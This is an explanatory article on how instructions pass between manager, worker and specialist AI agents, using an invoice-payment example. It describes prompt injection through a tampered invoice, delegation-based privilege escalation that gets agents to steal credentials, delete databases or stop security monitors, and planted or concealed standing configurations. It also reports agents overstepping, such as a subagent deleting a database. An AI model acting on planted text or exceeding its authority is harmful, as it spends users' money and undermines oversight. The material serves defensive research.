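# Cross-agent instruction abuse in manager, worker and specialist agent systems

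## How instructions pass from manager to specialist

Cross-agent instruction abuse occurs when a message from one AI agent leads another to do something its user never authorised. The receiving agent may misread a legitimate message, or the message may contain text that an outsider planted. Both happen in systems where a manager agent splits up a user's request and writes instructions for other agents, some of which can run code or move money. Such systems are recent, but their central weakness has been known in computer security since 1988 as the confused deputy problem.

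An agent of this kind is built on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces more text. To open a file or pay a bill, the model needs a harness, which is ordinary software that builds the model's input, runs programs on its behalf and can start other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the combination as a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats.

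The programs that a model can call are its tools. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, the model calls a tool by writing a message addressed to it by name. The tool runs, its response is added to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn. Unlike a web search, sending an email or making a payment changes something outside the conversation. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, counts payment interfaces among the privileged tools that agents now call.

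One agent can use another as a tool. Microsoft's *Agents as tools* describes how a developer gives an agent a name, a description and an input field so that a second agent can call it as it would a weather lookup. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* calls a system "manager-style" when a main agent calls specialists as helpers but stays responsible for the final answer. Many other sources call the manager an orchestrator or supervisor. Below the manager are workers, which often read outside material such as web pages and files, and specialists, which have a narrow job and a powerful tool. A brief is the text a manager writes to assign a task, and a handoff is the passing of a brief down or a result up.

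People build these hierarchies because a single agent performs worse when it has too many tools or roles. According to Microsoft, models choose better among a handful of tools than among dozens, and instructions that cover many roles at once make an agent less focused. Anthropic adds that several agents can work at the same time, and that a developer can withhold tools from an agent that doesn't need them.

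Reid and colleagues concluded from consultations with industry in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design, except in coding. An accounts department that ran the system in the following example would therefore be an early adopter.

### One request, three agents

A user at a company types, "pay this month's invoices that match a purchase order and are under €5,000; ask me about the rest". Three invoices have come in. Invoice A, for €4,800, is genuine and matches a purchase order. Invoice B is also genuine, but at €7,200 it is over the limit, so the user expects a question about it. Invoice C, for €3,900, also matches a purchase order, but someone has tampered with the file and added a note directing the payment to a new bank account.

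The manager receives the user's request. It cannot open the invoice folder or the bank account, so it writes a brief asking a worker to read this month's invoices and report the supplier, amount, purchase order and bank account for each. The harness starts the worker in a fresh conversation that contains this brief. The worker opens the three files and writes a report, which the manager receives as the result of a tool call. The manager compares the amounts with the limit and writes a second brief for the payments specialist, which calls the payment tool.

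| Agent | What its input holds | What its input lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The user's sentence; the worker's report | The invoice files |
| Worker | The first brief; the three files, with the note on invoice C | The user's sentence |
| Payments specialist | The second brief | The user's sentence; the files; the worker's report |

Each agent has standing instructions from whoever built the system. Beyond those, the specialist has only its brief. It learns of the €5,000 limit and the request to ask about the rest only if the manager includes them in the brief. If an account number in the brief came from a planted note, the specialist cannot tell that from its input.

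The vendors' documentation describes the same limited exchange. In Anthropic's agent software, a subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation and receives from the parent only the text of the call. Anthropic therefore advises developers to include in that text any file paths, error messages or decisions the subagent needs. The parent gets back only the subagent's final message. Microsoft gives an example in which a user asks for a flight to Paris and an expense claim. The travel agent receives the words "Book a flight to Paris" and returns a flight number and a price of $450. The expense agent is then told to file an expense for that flight and that sum, and cannot tell whether the user asked for either. Anthropic's subagents can also start subagents of their own, and each further brief is another rewriting of what the user typed.

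In some designs, the specialist receives more of the conversation. Anthropic also offers "forks", subagents that start with a copy of the conversation so far. In OpenAI's development kit, "handoff" has a narrower meaning than the one above, covering only transfers in which the new agent takes over the conversation and receives its whole history unless the developer filters it. Reid and colleagues describe customer-facing systems in which the specialist gets the full original context, and they see little scope for miscommunication there. A payments specialist with the full history could check the limit itself, but its input would also include any outside text in that history.

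### Role labels

A model receives its input as one long sequence of text, so the harness uses role labels to mark which parts are orders. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes current model interfaces as distinguishing system messages, user messages, the model's own output and tool output, with special markers separating them in the sequence. Developers train models to treat the labels as signs of authority. In OpenAI's ordering, system messages outrank messages from the developer who built the application, which outrank the user's. Tool output and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default. The application sets the role labels, which the model cannot do itself.

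In this scheme, the manager's brief ranks at the bottom when the manager writes it, because it is model output. The harness then opens a conversation for the specialist and commonly labels the brief as a user message. He et al. point out that the specialist thus receives as a user message something that no human user wrote. The new label raises the brief's rank without changing its words, and experiments show that rank can decide whether a model complies. OpenAI's definition of the user role does not guarantee a human author either, since it covers what people type and also serves as "a catch-all" for other data meant for the model.

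Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the conduct the company wants from its Claude models, uses "principals" for the parties on whose behalf Claude acts: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and users. The same roles apply when Claude directs other copies of Claude. The manager counts as "an operator and/or user" for its subagents, while anything they send back counts as information, not as an instruction. An agent's role depends on its place in the conversation, not on what kind of entity it is. This arrangement is sensible because a worker that treated every brief as mere information would get nothing done.

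A report is meant only to give the manager information, but the manager uses it to write the next brief, which the specialist treats as instructions. This makes the manager the weak point, because text in a report can end up as an instruction in the brief.

### The note on invoice C

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent reads, to make the agent act for the attacker. The note on invoice C is a small example. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes these attacks from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from a model. In the invoice example, the user is the victim, and the only access the attacker needs is a way to get a document into the company's invoice folder.

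Under the rules for role labels, the note should be harmless because it enters the worker's input as tool output. Anthropic discusses a very similar case, in which the user gives Claude an email with orders written in it. Claude is meant to treat the presence of those orders as a fact about the email when it decides how to help the user, and not to carry them out just because they are there. A worker that met this standard would report that invoice C includes a note asking for payment to a new account, and the manager could then ask the user about it.

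That standard is harder to meet with the invoice than with the email, because the brief asked the worker to find a bank account. A worker that copies the new account number into its report has followed only the manager's instructions. The number appears in the report beside the amount and the supplier's name, and the manager has no obvious reason to question it.

This route should have a trust boundary, a point where a message needs a check because the two sides do not hold the same authority. Chu organizes a survey of 116 security papers around such boundaries and divides agent systems into seven layers, one of them for coordination between agents. In the invoice system, the boundary could be where the file enters the worker, where the report enters the manager, where the brief enters the specialist, or just before the payment tool runs. Only the first looks like a boundary with the outside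 world. After it, every message passes between the company's own agents, so a designer could easily conclude that no further check is necessary.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of the mistake in that conclusion. Hardy's story, which he called nearly true, is about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in SYSX, so Tymshare's staff let it write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

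One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, which were lost.

Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to files in it. Banning only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the compiler got its licence.

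Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources". It had the user's authority to write the user's output and Tymshare's authority to write the statistics, but it could not specify which to use for a given file. A program in this position, which uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, is called a confused deputy. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's own solution was a different way of granting permissions.

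The payments specialist is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. Its access to the company's bank account corresponds to the compiler's licence, and the account number in the brief corresponds to the file name. The access was granted for paying suppliers but works for any payee. When the specialist calls the payment tool, the bank checks whether the company may make payments, and it may. Whoever wrote the note on invoice C therefore needs no authority over the company's money, and has none. The obvious fixes are also as difficult here as Hardy found them. The specialist cannot simply refuse every unfamiliar account, because suppliers do change banks.

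The parallel is loose in one respect, since Tymshare's user gave the file name directly to the compiler, whereas the account number reaches the specialist through the worker and the manager, and arrives under the manager's authority. Any agent on that route can be a deputy. Triedman and colleagues apply the term to subagents that read hostile content and pass its demands upward as if they were trustworthy results. Reid and colleagues study the agents that receive requests, which tend to assume that someone has authorized whatever comes from upstream. They expect the failure in any system that does not recheck authority with the principal at each step.

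### Misreading and exploitation

A specialist can make a wrong payment without an attacker's involvement by misreading an honest brief. Suppose the manager's brief reads "Handle invoices A and B; B is over the limit", meaning that B should wait. The specialist, whose input lacks the words "ask me about the rest", takes the second clause for a passing remark and pays both. Reid and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example in which a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate but incomplete request, the booking agent fills the gaps with the usual profile of an executive who travels from head office, and the contractor gets a business-class fare from the wrong airport.

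Invoice C is a case of exploitation, because the specialist acts on a third party's text with the manager's authority. OpenAI classes both misunderstanding and exploitation as the pursuit of a wrong objective. Its example of misunderstanding is an assistant that deletes all the files when told to "clean up my desktop", and its example of outside influence is an assistant that follows malicious instructions hidden in a website. Someone reading the specialist's own log could hardly distinguish the two failures, since in each case a brief arrives from the manager and a payment follows.

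One way to tell the two cases apart is to remove the outsider's text and run the task again. The specialist still pays invoice B, because no outsider had anything to do with it, but the €3,900 for invoice C now goes to the real supplier. A fuller brief would probably have stopped the specialist from paying invoice B. It might not have helped with invoice C, because the manager could write that the invoice matches a purchase order, is under the limit and is payable to the account stated, and the specialist could follow that brief correctly and still pay the wrong account. He and colleagues likewise assume, in the attacks they study, that every component may behave exactly as its makers configured and trained it.

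## How a specialist misreads an honest instruction

An honest brief can still lead to a wrong payment. The manager may leave out a limit when it rewrites the user's request, or the specialist may take a word in the brief to mean something the manager didn't intend. The specialist may also lack the facts it needs to recognize that the task is a mistake, or guess at a missing detail when it should ask.

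### A limit that the manager drops

Suppose invoice B, for €7,200, matches a purchase order, and the manager attaches it and writes to the payments specialist, "Pay the attached matched invoices." The specialist follows this instruction exactly and pays the €7,200. The manager kept the task and the matching condition but left out the €5,000 limit and the instruction to ask.

Measurements in *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) suggest that summaries lose some kinds of content much more readily than others. The researchers wrote 36 workplace scenarios in which one agent summarises a conversation for another. Each conversation contained facts the next agent needed, such as times and names, and restrictions on the use of sensitive facts, such as "for the coordinator only". A language model, which the researchers had checked against human labels, scored how well each item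 survived, from 1 for intact to 0 for absent.

| Model | Restrictions, baseline | Restrictions, 40-word summary | Restrictions, 25-word summary | Facts, 25-word summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

In the 25-word summaries, between 25% and 39% of the restrictions disappeared entirely, while none of the facts did. The cause remains unclear. Wang and colleagues tested whether models cut restrictions first because they take them for background, but relabelling the same restrictions as instructions changed survival by at most about 0.07 in either direction. The result may not fully apply to invoice B, because these restrictions concerned privacy, and the researchers counted constraints on the task itself among the facts that survived. A spending limit could be classed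 as either a restriction or a task constraint.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that should stop an action. In its experiments, a reviewer noticed that a required approval was missing, a model wrote the handoff, and a specialist that could not see the full policy chose what to do. When the handoff stated the rule in full, the specialist never took the forbidden action. After an ordinary two-step summary, the rule no longer read as binding in any of the 48 cases, and the specialist took the forbidden action in 54.2% of them. The handoff could still mention the missing approval, for instance as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. In the main experiment, the specialist took the forbidden action most often, at 60.8%, when the handoff left the approval for the next agent to sort out.

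Sun and colleagues prompted the models to write lossy handoffs and told the specialist not to let a mere caveat stop it, so these rates show what happens once a rule has weakened, but not how often managers weaken rules in practice. Results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, one DeepSeek model took the forbidden action in 58.3% of runs, and GPT-5.4-mini never did.

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from a finance benchmark by Li and Wang. Using a model with 32 billion parameters, the loss of policy facts rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% when a manager delegated to subagents.

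### A word that the specialist reads differently

*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, says that a subagent interprets its brief "according to its own persona and context". Suppose the manager remembers the limit and writes "Process invoice B", meaning for the specialist to queue it for the user's approval. In an accounts department, processing an invoice can mean recording it, queueing it or paying it. The specialist's standing instructions describe a payments agent and its only tool makes payments, so it pays the invoice.

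Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a real case in the company's research product, where a manager splits a question among subagents that search in parallel. At first the manager wrote short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Each reading was reasonable, since the brief did not specify a period or divide the work. Anthropic gives no figure for how often this happened.

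Restrictions can fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues varied only the wording of a restriction and counted how often the next agent disclosed the sensitive fact. With no restriction, GPT-5-mini disclosed it in 44 of 48 outputs. That fell to 35 with "use discretion", 6 with "please consider not disclosing", and 2 with a plain statement that the fact was confidential. The other two models followed a similar pattern. If a manager wrote "be careful with large invoices", that restriction would probably not stop the payment of invoice B.

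Even a phrase that sounds definite can be ambiguous. In *I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't*, a developer who ran several agents at once describes a brief that called one file "out of scope". The developer meant that the agent must leave the file alone, but an automated check stopped the brief because agents also use those words to excuse skipped work. The developer replaced the phrase with orders not to touch, merge or delete the file.

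### A task that is wrong only as a whole

Complete and clear briefs can still lead to a bad result when several tasks combine. Suppose the user had also said that this month's payments must not exceed €8,000 in total. The manager gives invoice A, for €4,800, to one payments specialist and invoice C, for €3,900, to another. Each invoice is under €5,000, but together they come to €8,700. Neither specialist can detect the problem from its own brief.

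Chen and colleagues built such requirements into 48 synthetic tasks about IT access, finance approvals and new suppliers. Two workers each chose some of the settings, and the main requirement in every task depended on both sets of choices. Another agent, the merger, combined their proposals into a final decision. When the manager wrote its briefs in ordinary prose, with no attacker present, the system broke at least one requirement in 62.5% of runs.

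Lost information accounts for only part of that figure. The model, Qwen3-8B, is small and struggled with the tasks themselves. When Chen and colleagues ran a version with a perfect list of requirements and a program that checked the final decision, the system still had to give up in 39.6% of runs, because the merger could not produce a valid decision even after one retry.

An action that is safe for someone working alone can also become harmful because of other agents' work. The developer reported saving two files to a shared code repository, but the same operation included 32 files that two other agents had marked for deletion and not finished with.

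The manager can lack context too. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search systems, describes a manager that told a subagent to find a growth figure on the World Bank's website. The site's rules for automated visitors blocked access to the page. Unless the subagent reports such a failure, the manager lacks that information and may base its next brief on a false assumption.

Agents seldom become cautious when information is missing. Wang and colleagues examined 40 handoffs written without any mention of privacy. Almost all passed on the sensitive fact, and only three added any restriction on its use.

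### Guessing and overstepping

A specialist can sometimes tell that its brief is incomplete. Suppose the manager writes "Pay invoice B if it is within the limit" without stating the limit. The specialist should ask what the limit is. But if its standing instructions mention that the payment tool accepts up to €10,000, it might mistake that for the limit and pay.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build agent software, includes a similar guess. The manager, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, asked a coding subagent for a program to review contracts but left out the name of the field that would contain the contract, "file_data". The subagent's program tried "content", "data" and "b64", so it never read the contract. Opus 4.8 is a 2026 model, so recent models can still make this kind of omission.

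An agent can also make a decision that belongs to another agent. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, found this in ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. The chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive agent's agreement. A payments specialist would overstep in the same way if it decided that the user would surely approve invoice B.

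### How often agents fail each other

Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 traces (full records of a run) from seven open-source systems. ChatDev, MetaGPT and HyperAgent write software. AppWorld has a supervisor directing agents that operate simulated services such as email. AG2 worked on mathematics, Magentic-One on general tasks involving websites and files, and OpenManus on programming tasks. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, all well behind the models of late 2026. The systems failed between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, though on different tests.

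To find out why, six experts read about 150 traces without a fixed list of categories and named the failures they saw. Three annotators then labelled traces independently and revised the definitions until they agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88. OpenAI's o1 labelled the full collection with the resulting list of 14 failure modes. Its kappa with the experts was lower, at 0.77, and it missed roughly a quarter of the failures they marked.

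The list has three categories. The totals in this table are sums of the shares that Cemri and colleagues give for each mode. The totals add up to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of all labelled failures, not of all runs.

| Category | Share | Modes that bear on misread briefs |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification (11.8%); losing conversation history (2.8%); disobeying a role (1.5%) |
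| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.4% | Failing to ask for clarification (6.8%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.85%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%); missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) |

The 0.85% figure for withheld information may understate how often managers drop a limit, because some of those cases could be classified as other failures. When invoice B was paid, the manager had withheld the limit from the specialist, but the system as a whole had also disobeyed the user's specification, so an annotator could reasonably choose either label. Cemri and colleagues warn that missing information can result from withholding, ignored input or lost history.

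The shares also depend on how the seven systems were built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the agents in these systems shared a manager and a workspace. Three of the failure modes (repeating steps, losing history and restarting a conversation) do not arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context, as the payments specialist does. Those three make up about 21% of the failures, so the percentages are a poor guide to the invoice system.

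Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not solve these problems, and they improved ChatDev without changing its model. Giving the chief executive agent the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, and checking the finished program against its overall purpose raised it by 15.6%, but many tasks still failed. The wide gap between models in Sun and colleagues' experiments suggests that the model also matters a good deal.

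### Writing a complete brief

Anthropic responded to vague briefs by teaching the manager to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. A brief for the payments specialist might then read, "Pay invoice A, €4,800. Do not pay any invoice of €5,000 or more. Do not pay invoice B, which is waiting for the user's decision. Report each payment you make."

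The explicit prohibitions are probably the most valuable part. Sun and colleagues tried repairing weakened handoffs one element at a time. With no repair, the specialist took the forbidden action in 81.2% of cases. Stating which approval was missing reduced the rate only to 73.4%, but labeling the action as blocked reduced it to zero. By analogy, "do not pay invoice B" would be a much stronger safeguard than "invoice B is over the limit".

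The instruction need not be much longer. For GPT-5-mini, raising the cap from 25 to 40 words brought the survival of restrictions from 0.69 back up to 0.92. Getting the manager to use the space well is harder. Wang and colleagues found disclosures in 58 of 288 outputs from GPT-5-mini and 42 of 288 from DeepSeek, even with instructions to preserve restrictions. A manager that has overlooked the €5,000 limit will also overlook it when filling in Anthropic's four points.

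### Passing on the user's own words

The harness could attach the user's original sentence to every brief, so that the limit would reach the specialist whatever the manager wrote. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study, MasDrift, in which reminding each agent of the original request reduced unauthorised actions. In their own system, the manager must quote the user's words for each requirement, and a program discards any quotation that does not appear in the request. This check catches invented requirements but not missing ones. The manager captured the main requirement correctly in 80.9% of its lists, and in the rest it was absent or wrong.

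An agent that can see a limit may still break it. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, working as a single agent, the whole conversation with every restriction in place, it disclosed the sensitive fact in 20 of 48 outputs. When it received a handoff with an explicit restriction, it disclosed the fact in only 2 of 48. A short, direct order can therefore work better than the full context, so it is safer to add the user's sentence to a good brief than to replace the brief with it. Including the sentence also lets a reviewer compare the brief with it, as a later section discusses.

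### Letting the specialist ask

In conversation, a person who notices a misunderstanding can correct it in the next message, but a manager that has briefed a specialist usually can't. In Anthropic's 2025 system, the manager waited for its subagents to finish and could not steer them in the meantime. A specialist that could send a question back could ask what "within the limit" meant instead of guessing.

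Permission to ask is not enough, however. The AppWorld agents that Cemri and colleagues studied had instructions to ask their supervisor for clarification. In one trace, the agent for the phone service knew what format a username needed but did not tell the supervisor. The supervisor did not ask, and the logins kept failing.

A firm instruction to seek approval works better. Sun and colleagues replayed 64 weakened handoffs and told the specialist to request human approval, which cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. But every task lacked an approval, so the experiment could not show how often the specialist would ask needlessly. Delegating would save the user little time if the specialist asked before every payment, but if it asked only when it noticed a gap, it would still pay invoice B, because "Pay the attached matched invoices" looks complete.

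### Writing limits as fields

A brief can also include a limit as a separate data field. The harness could refuse any brief to the payments specialist that lacked a maximum amount, and a program could compare that amount with the invoice before the payment tool ran. Wang and colleagues tested a similar method for privacy by attaching to each fact a list of the people allowed to see it. Disclosures fell to zero in 48 outputs for both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek.

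But they had filled in those lists from the known correct answers. When 5% of the entries were wrong, two or three disclosures returned. When the permissions were reversed, GPT-5-mini disclosed the fact in 44 of 48 outputs, as often as with no restriction. In the invoice system, if the manager entered €10,000 as the maximum, the program would approve the wrong payment. Credentials that cap the specialist's spending, examined in a later section, would not depend on the manager copying the figure correctly.

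Structured fields also do little unless something checks them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B, moving the requirements from prose into fields lowered the rate of broken requirements only from 62.5% to 56.2%. Rewriting them as formulas that a program could check lowered it to 14.6%, but the system then abandoned 39.6% of tasks, so it completed no more of them correctly than it had with plain fields. With two other models, the rate was slightly higher with checked formulas than with plain fields (11.1% against 2.8% for gpt-oss-20b, and 16.7% against 8.3% for gemma-4-12b), though the researchers did not test whether those differences were due to chance.

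When Chen and colleagues supplied perfect formulas to Qwen3-8B, no broken requirement got through. The remaining errors had come from turning the user's request into formulas. That step is easy for "under €5,000" but much harder for "ask me if anything looks unusual", which gives a program nothing definite to check.

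## How outside text becomes an order from the manager

The wrong payment for invoice B happened without an attacker, but invoice C goes wrong because the manager's order to the payments specialist contains an outsider's text.

Planted text enters the system as tool output, which has the lowest authority. If the manager copies part of it into a brief, which is labeled as a user message, those words gain the same authority as something the user typed.

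On this route, the harness attaches a real role label to the outside text as part of normal delegation. Even a specialist that respects role labels perfectly, as a later section on training describes, will therefore follow the text. An older family of attacks relies on forged labels instead, using planted text that imitates the markers around a user's message in the hope that the model will mistake it for one.

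### Three levels of authority

He and colleagues call this rise in rank instruction privilege escalation. They sort the instructions and data in a model's input into three levels:

- The tool level holds whatever tools return, such as the contents of files and the output of commands.
- The user level holds user messages and any task that the harness presents as a user's request.
- The system-effective level holds text that ranks above ordinary user messages, such as system prompts, developer messages and a specialist's standing instructions.

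The levels are ordered tool < user < system-effective. For a piece of text *c*, P(*c*) is the level at which it first entered the system, and P_har(*c*) is the level the harness gives it in a later input. Escalation occurs when P_har(*c*) > P(*c*).

P(*c*) depends on how the text arrived, not on the file's name or location. If an agent opens a project file with a file-reading tool, the contents enter at the tool level. But a harness also loads certain files automatically at startup, and the same text then enters at the user level or higher. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared 12 harnesses in *What's in Your Agent's Context?* and found that developers disagree about the right level. A project's file of standing instructions enters as a user message in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, but as a system message in six of the others.

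The definition covers more than attacks. Invoice A's genuine account number also enters as tool output and ends up in a brief, so it escalates too. He and colleagues accept this, since they count a rise in level as escalation even if no agent acts on the text. A manager that could never pass outside information into a brief could not tell the specialist whom to pay. This is a difficulty for the rule, discussed later, that a label may never rise.

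### One request in two positions

To test whether the change of position matters, He and colleagues gave one model the same request in two ways. They ran Codex with GPT-5.5 on a repository (a shared project folder) that an attacker controlled. The request was to start a server program that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. The program's source code showed this openly, so the model could find the danger by reading it.

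In the first run, the manager read the request in a project file. It inspected the server program, recognised what the program did and refused to start it. In the second run, the manager passed the task to a subagent, which received it as a user message and started the server.

The manager in the second run had delegated a task that the same model refused to carry out itself. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), a study of how agents leak private data, suggests a possible reason. It found that agents treat a project's documentation as trusted guidance for the task at hand. A model may also see delegating a step as less serious than performing it.

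The comparison does not isolate the effect of the label, because the subagent received the request both as a user message and as a short order in a fresh conversation, without the file in which the manager had found it. The privacy experiments by Wang and colleagues, described in the previous section, suggest that a short, direct order can have more influence than the same content in a long conversation. He and colleagues do not report a test that gave a fresh subagent the same short text as tool output, which would have better separated the effect of the label from that of the missing context. As a defence, giving briefs a lower label would help a good deal if the label is responsible, but if the missing context is responsible, the specialist would also need to know where the request came from.

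### Thirteen objectives on six harnesses

The main experiments used six coding harnesses, each with one model. The user gave the agent a harmless task, which was to set up and launch a to-do list application from the attacker's repository. The researchers tested 13 attacker objectives, including stealing credentials, deleting a database, stopping a security monitor and gaining remote control of the machine. All the planted text entered at the tool level. The researchers left the harmful code in plain, readable form so that concealment could not explain a successful attack.

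As a baseline, He and colleagues tried three known prompt injection methods in which the planted text stays at the tool level. They allowed ten attempts for each method and capped the delegation attacks at ten attempts per objective. The table gives the results without a permission reviewer. The column for ordinary injection shows the most successful of the three methods.

| Harness and model | Objectives by ordinary injection | Objectives by delegation | Success per attempt by delegation | Success once relabelled |
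|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% | 100% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% | 100% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% | 96.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% | 96.2% |

Ordinary injection worked for 9 of the 78 combinations of harness and objective, while delegation worked for all 78. Three of the harnesses have an optional permission reviewer, which the relabelled briefs also misled. Across these three configurations and the six in the table, the attack succeeded in an average of 97.3% of cases where the text had been relabelled, and in 31.7% to 100% of all attempts.

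Forged labels did especially badly. The method that imitated a user message achieved three objectives on Gemini CLI and none elsewhere. The models often recognised the imitation as an attack, whereas a real label gives them no such clue.

The difference between the two kinds of attack is probably somewhat exaggerated, because He and colleagues took the baseline methods from earlier studies but designed the delegation attacks themselves and adapted them to the harness. They also used a different approach for Claude Code than for the other five harnesses, because its model was more likely to treat open requests to delegate as suspicious. The per-attempt rates are therefore a poor way to rank the harnesses by safety.

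### Where the attacks failed

The figures also indicate that the manager resisted more often than the subagents did. Multiplying the reported averages by the 13 objectives gives about 134 delegation attempts without a reviewer. In 53 of these, the planted text never reached a subagent as a user message. In the other 81 it did, and 78 of those succeeded. On Claude Code, 28 of 41 attempts failed before the text was relabelled as a user message, and none failed afterwards.

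Nearly all the protection therefore came from managers that did not pass the task on. Subagents on Kimi, OpenCode and Gemini CLI occasionally inspected the program and asked the user to confirm. In one Claude Code run, the subagent deleted the application's database, then warned the user and asked whether they had wanted that. A payments specialist that behaved this way would ask the user only after sending the money.

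Each rate is based on few runs. The researchers recorded one success for each objective and appear to have stopped there, so the 100% for Codex means 13 successes in 13 attempts. A true rate of 80% would still produce that result about one time in eighteen. The lower rates are not very reassuring either, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, as a later section discusses.

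Operations other than delegation also raise a text's level. Some harnesses let an agent schedule a task for later or store a goal, which the harness sends back to the agent until the work is finished. The stored text can return as a user message. He et al. tested four such routes in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code and achieved all 13 objectives on each. An agent working alone can therefore receive an outsider's text as its user's order, perhaps days after reading the document that contained it.

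### Planted text as standing configuration

In the second form of escalation, planted text becomes part of a specialist's configuration. Its effects last much longer than those of a relabelled brief, which are limited to one conversation.

A harness usually keeps a specialist's standing instructions in a file and loads them each time the specialist starts. If an outsider's text leads an agent to install or change such a file, the harness will then load the outsider's words at the system-effective level, where they rank above the manager's briefs. The words remain in the file after the conversation ends, even if someone deletes the document that first carried them. Even an innocent request from the next user may therefore go to a specialist with altered instructions.

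Li and colleagues distinguish between text rising to a role with more authority and text spreading to a wider scope, from a single session to every session in a project or to everything the user runs. In the 12 harnesses, they confirmed 282 sources from which a harness fills a model's input, 183 of which enter as system messages. Pairing lower sources with higher ones gave 1,761 possible routes to a higher role, a wider scope or both, and 821 of these involved a wider scope.

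The researchers tested each route in two runs. In the first, they placed an instruction in the lower source and checked whether the agent copied it to the higher one. They then removed the original instruction and restarted the harness with an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5, the instruction was present in the second run on 1,315 routes, and the agent obeyed it on 1,034. The test instructions were harmless, such as adding a tag to a reply, so these figures are better evidence of how readily text can move and persist than of whether a model would obey a dangerous instruction.

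He and colleagues tested dangerous instructions in two stages. In the first, they tried to get the altered specialist installed, which succeeded in 46.2% of trials on Claude Code, 76.9% on Qwen Code, 84.6% on Kimi and 100% on the other three. Success in the second stage depended on how openly the configuration stated its purpose. When it spelled out the harmful behaviour, the attack succeeded for 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration. Claude Code refused every time, while OpenCode carried out all 13 objectives. When the harmful part was kept out of the specialist's direct view, the attack succeeded for all 117 combinations, at rates between 61.9% and 100% per attempt.

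So high rank alone was not enough to make every model do something plainly harmful. He and colleagues think the concealed version succeeded more often because models tend to follow the steps in their standing instructions and check nothing beyond them. The per-attempt rates seem to count only attempts made after installation was complete, so the chance of an attack succeeding from start to finish is lower. For Claude Code with a permission reviewer, that chance is about 35% if the two stages are independent.

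Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about such attacks, described a forerunner of this idea in Johann Rehberger's work on computers that run several coding agents. Rehberger had earlier shown that planted text could make an agent loosen its own safety settings. Some developers responded by preventing agents from changing their own settings, but one agent could still change another's.

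### Invoice C at the payments specialist

The new account number for invoice C gains authority when the manager passes it to the specialist. The number is at the tool level in both the file and the worker's report. The manager then writes, "Pay invoice C, €3,900, to the account in the report," and adds the number. The specialist receives this as a user message. Users are entitled to say which account to pay, so the specialist treats the message as an ordinary order and pays the attacker.

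The specialist could have been more careful if it had received the note itself, labelled as part of a supplier's file. It would at least have had a reason to ask why the account had changed.

The experiments don't show how often this would happen. He and colleagues tested only coding agents, which can run programs and edit files as part of their normal work. The attacker controlled an entire repository and knew how each harness builds its inputs, whereas the person behind invoice C controls one document. The manager in the experiments also read the planted text directly, while the account number has to pass through the worker's report, which might mention the note.

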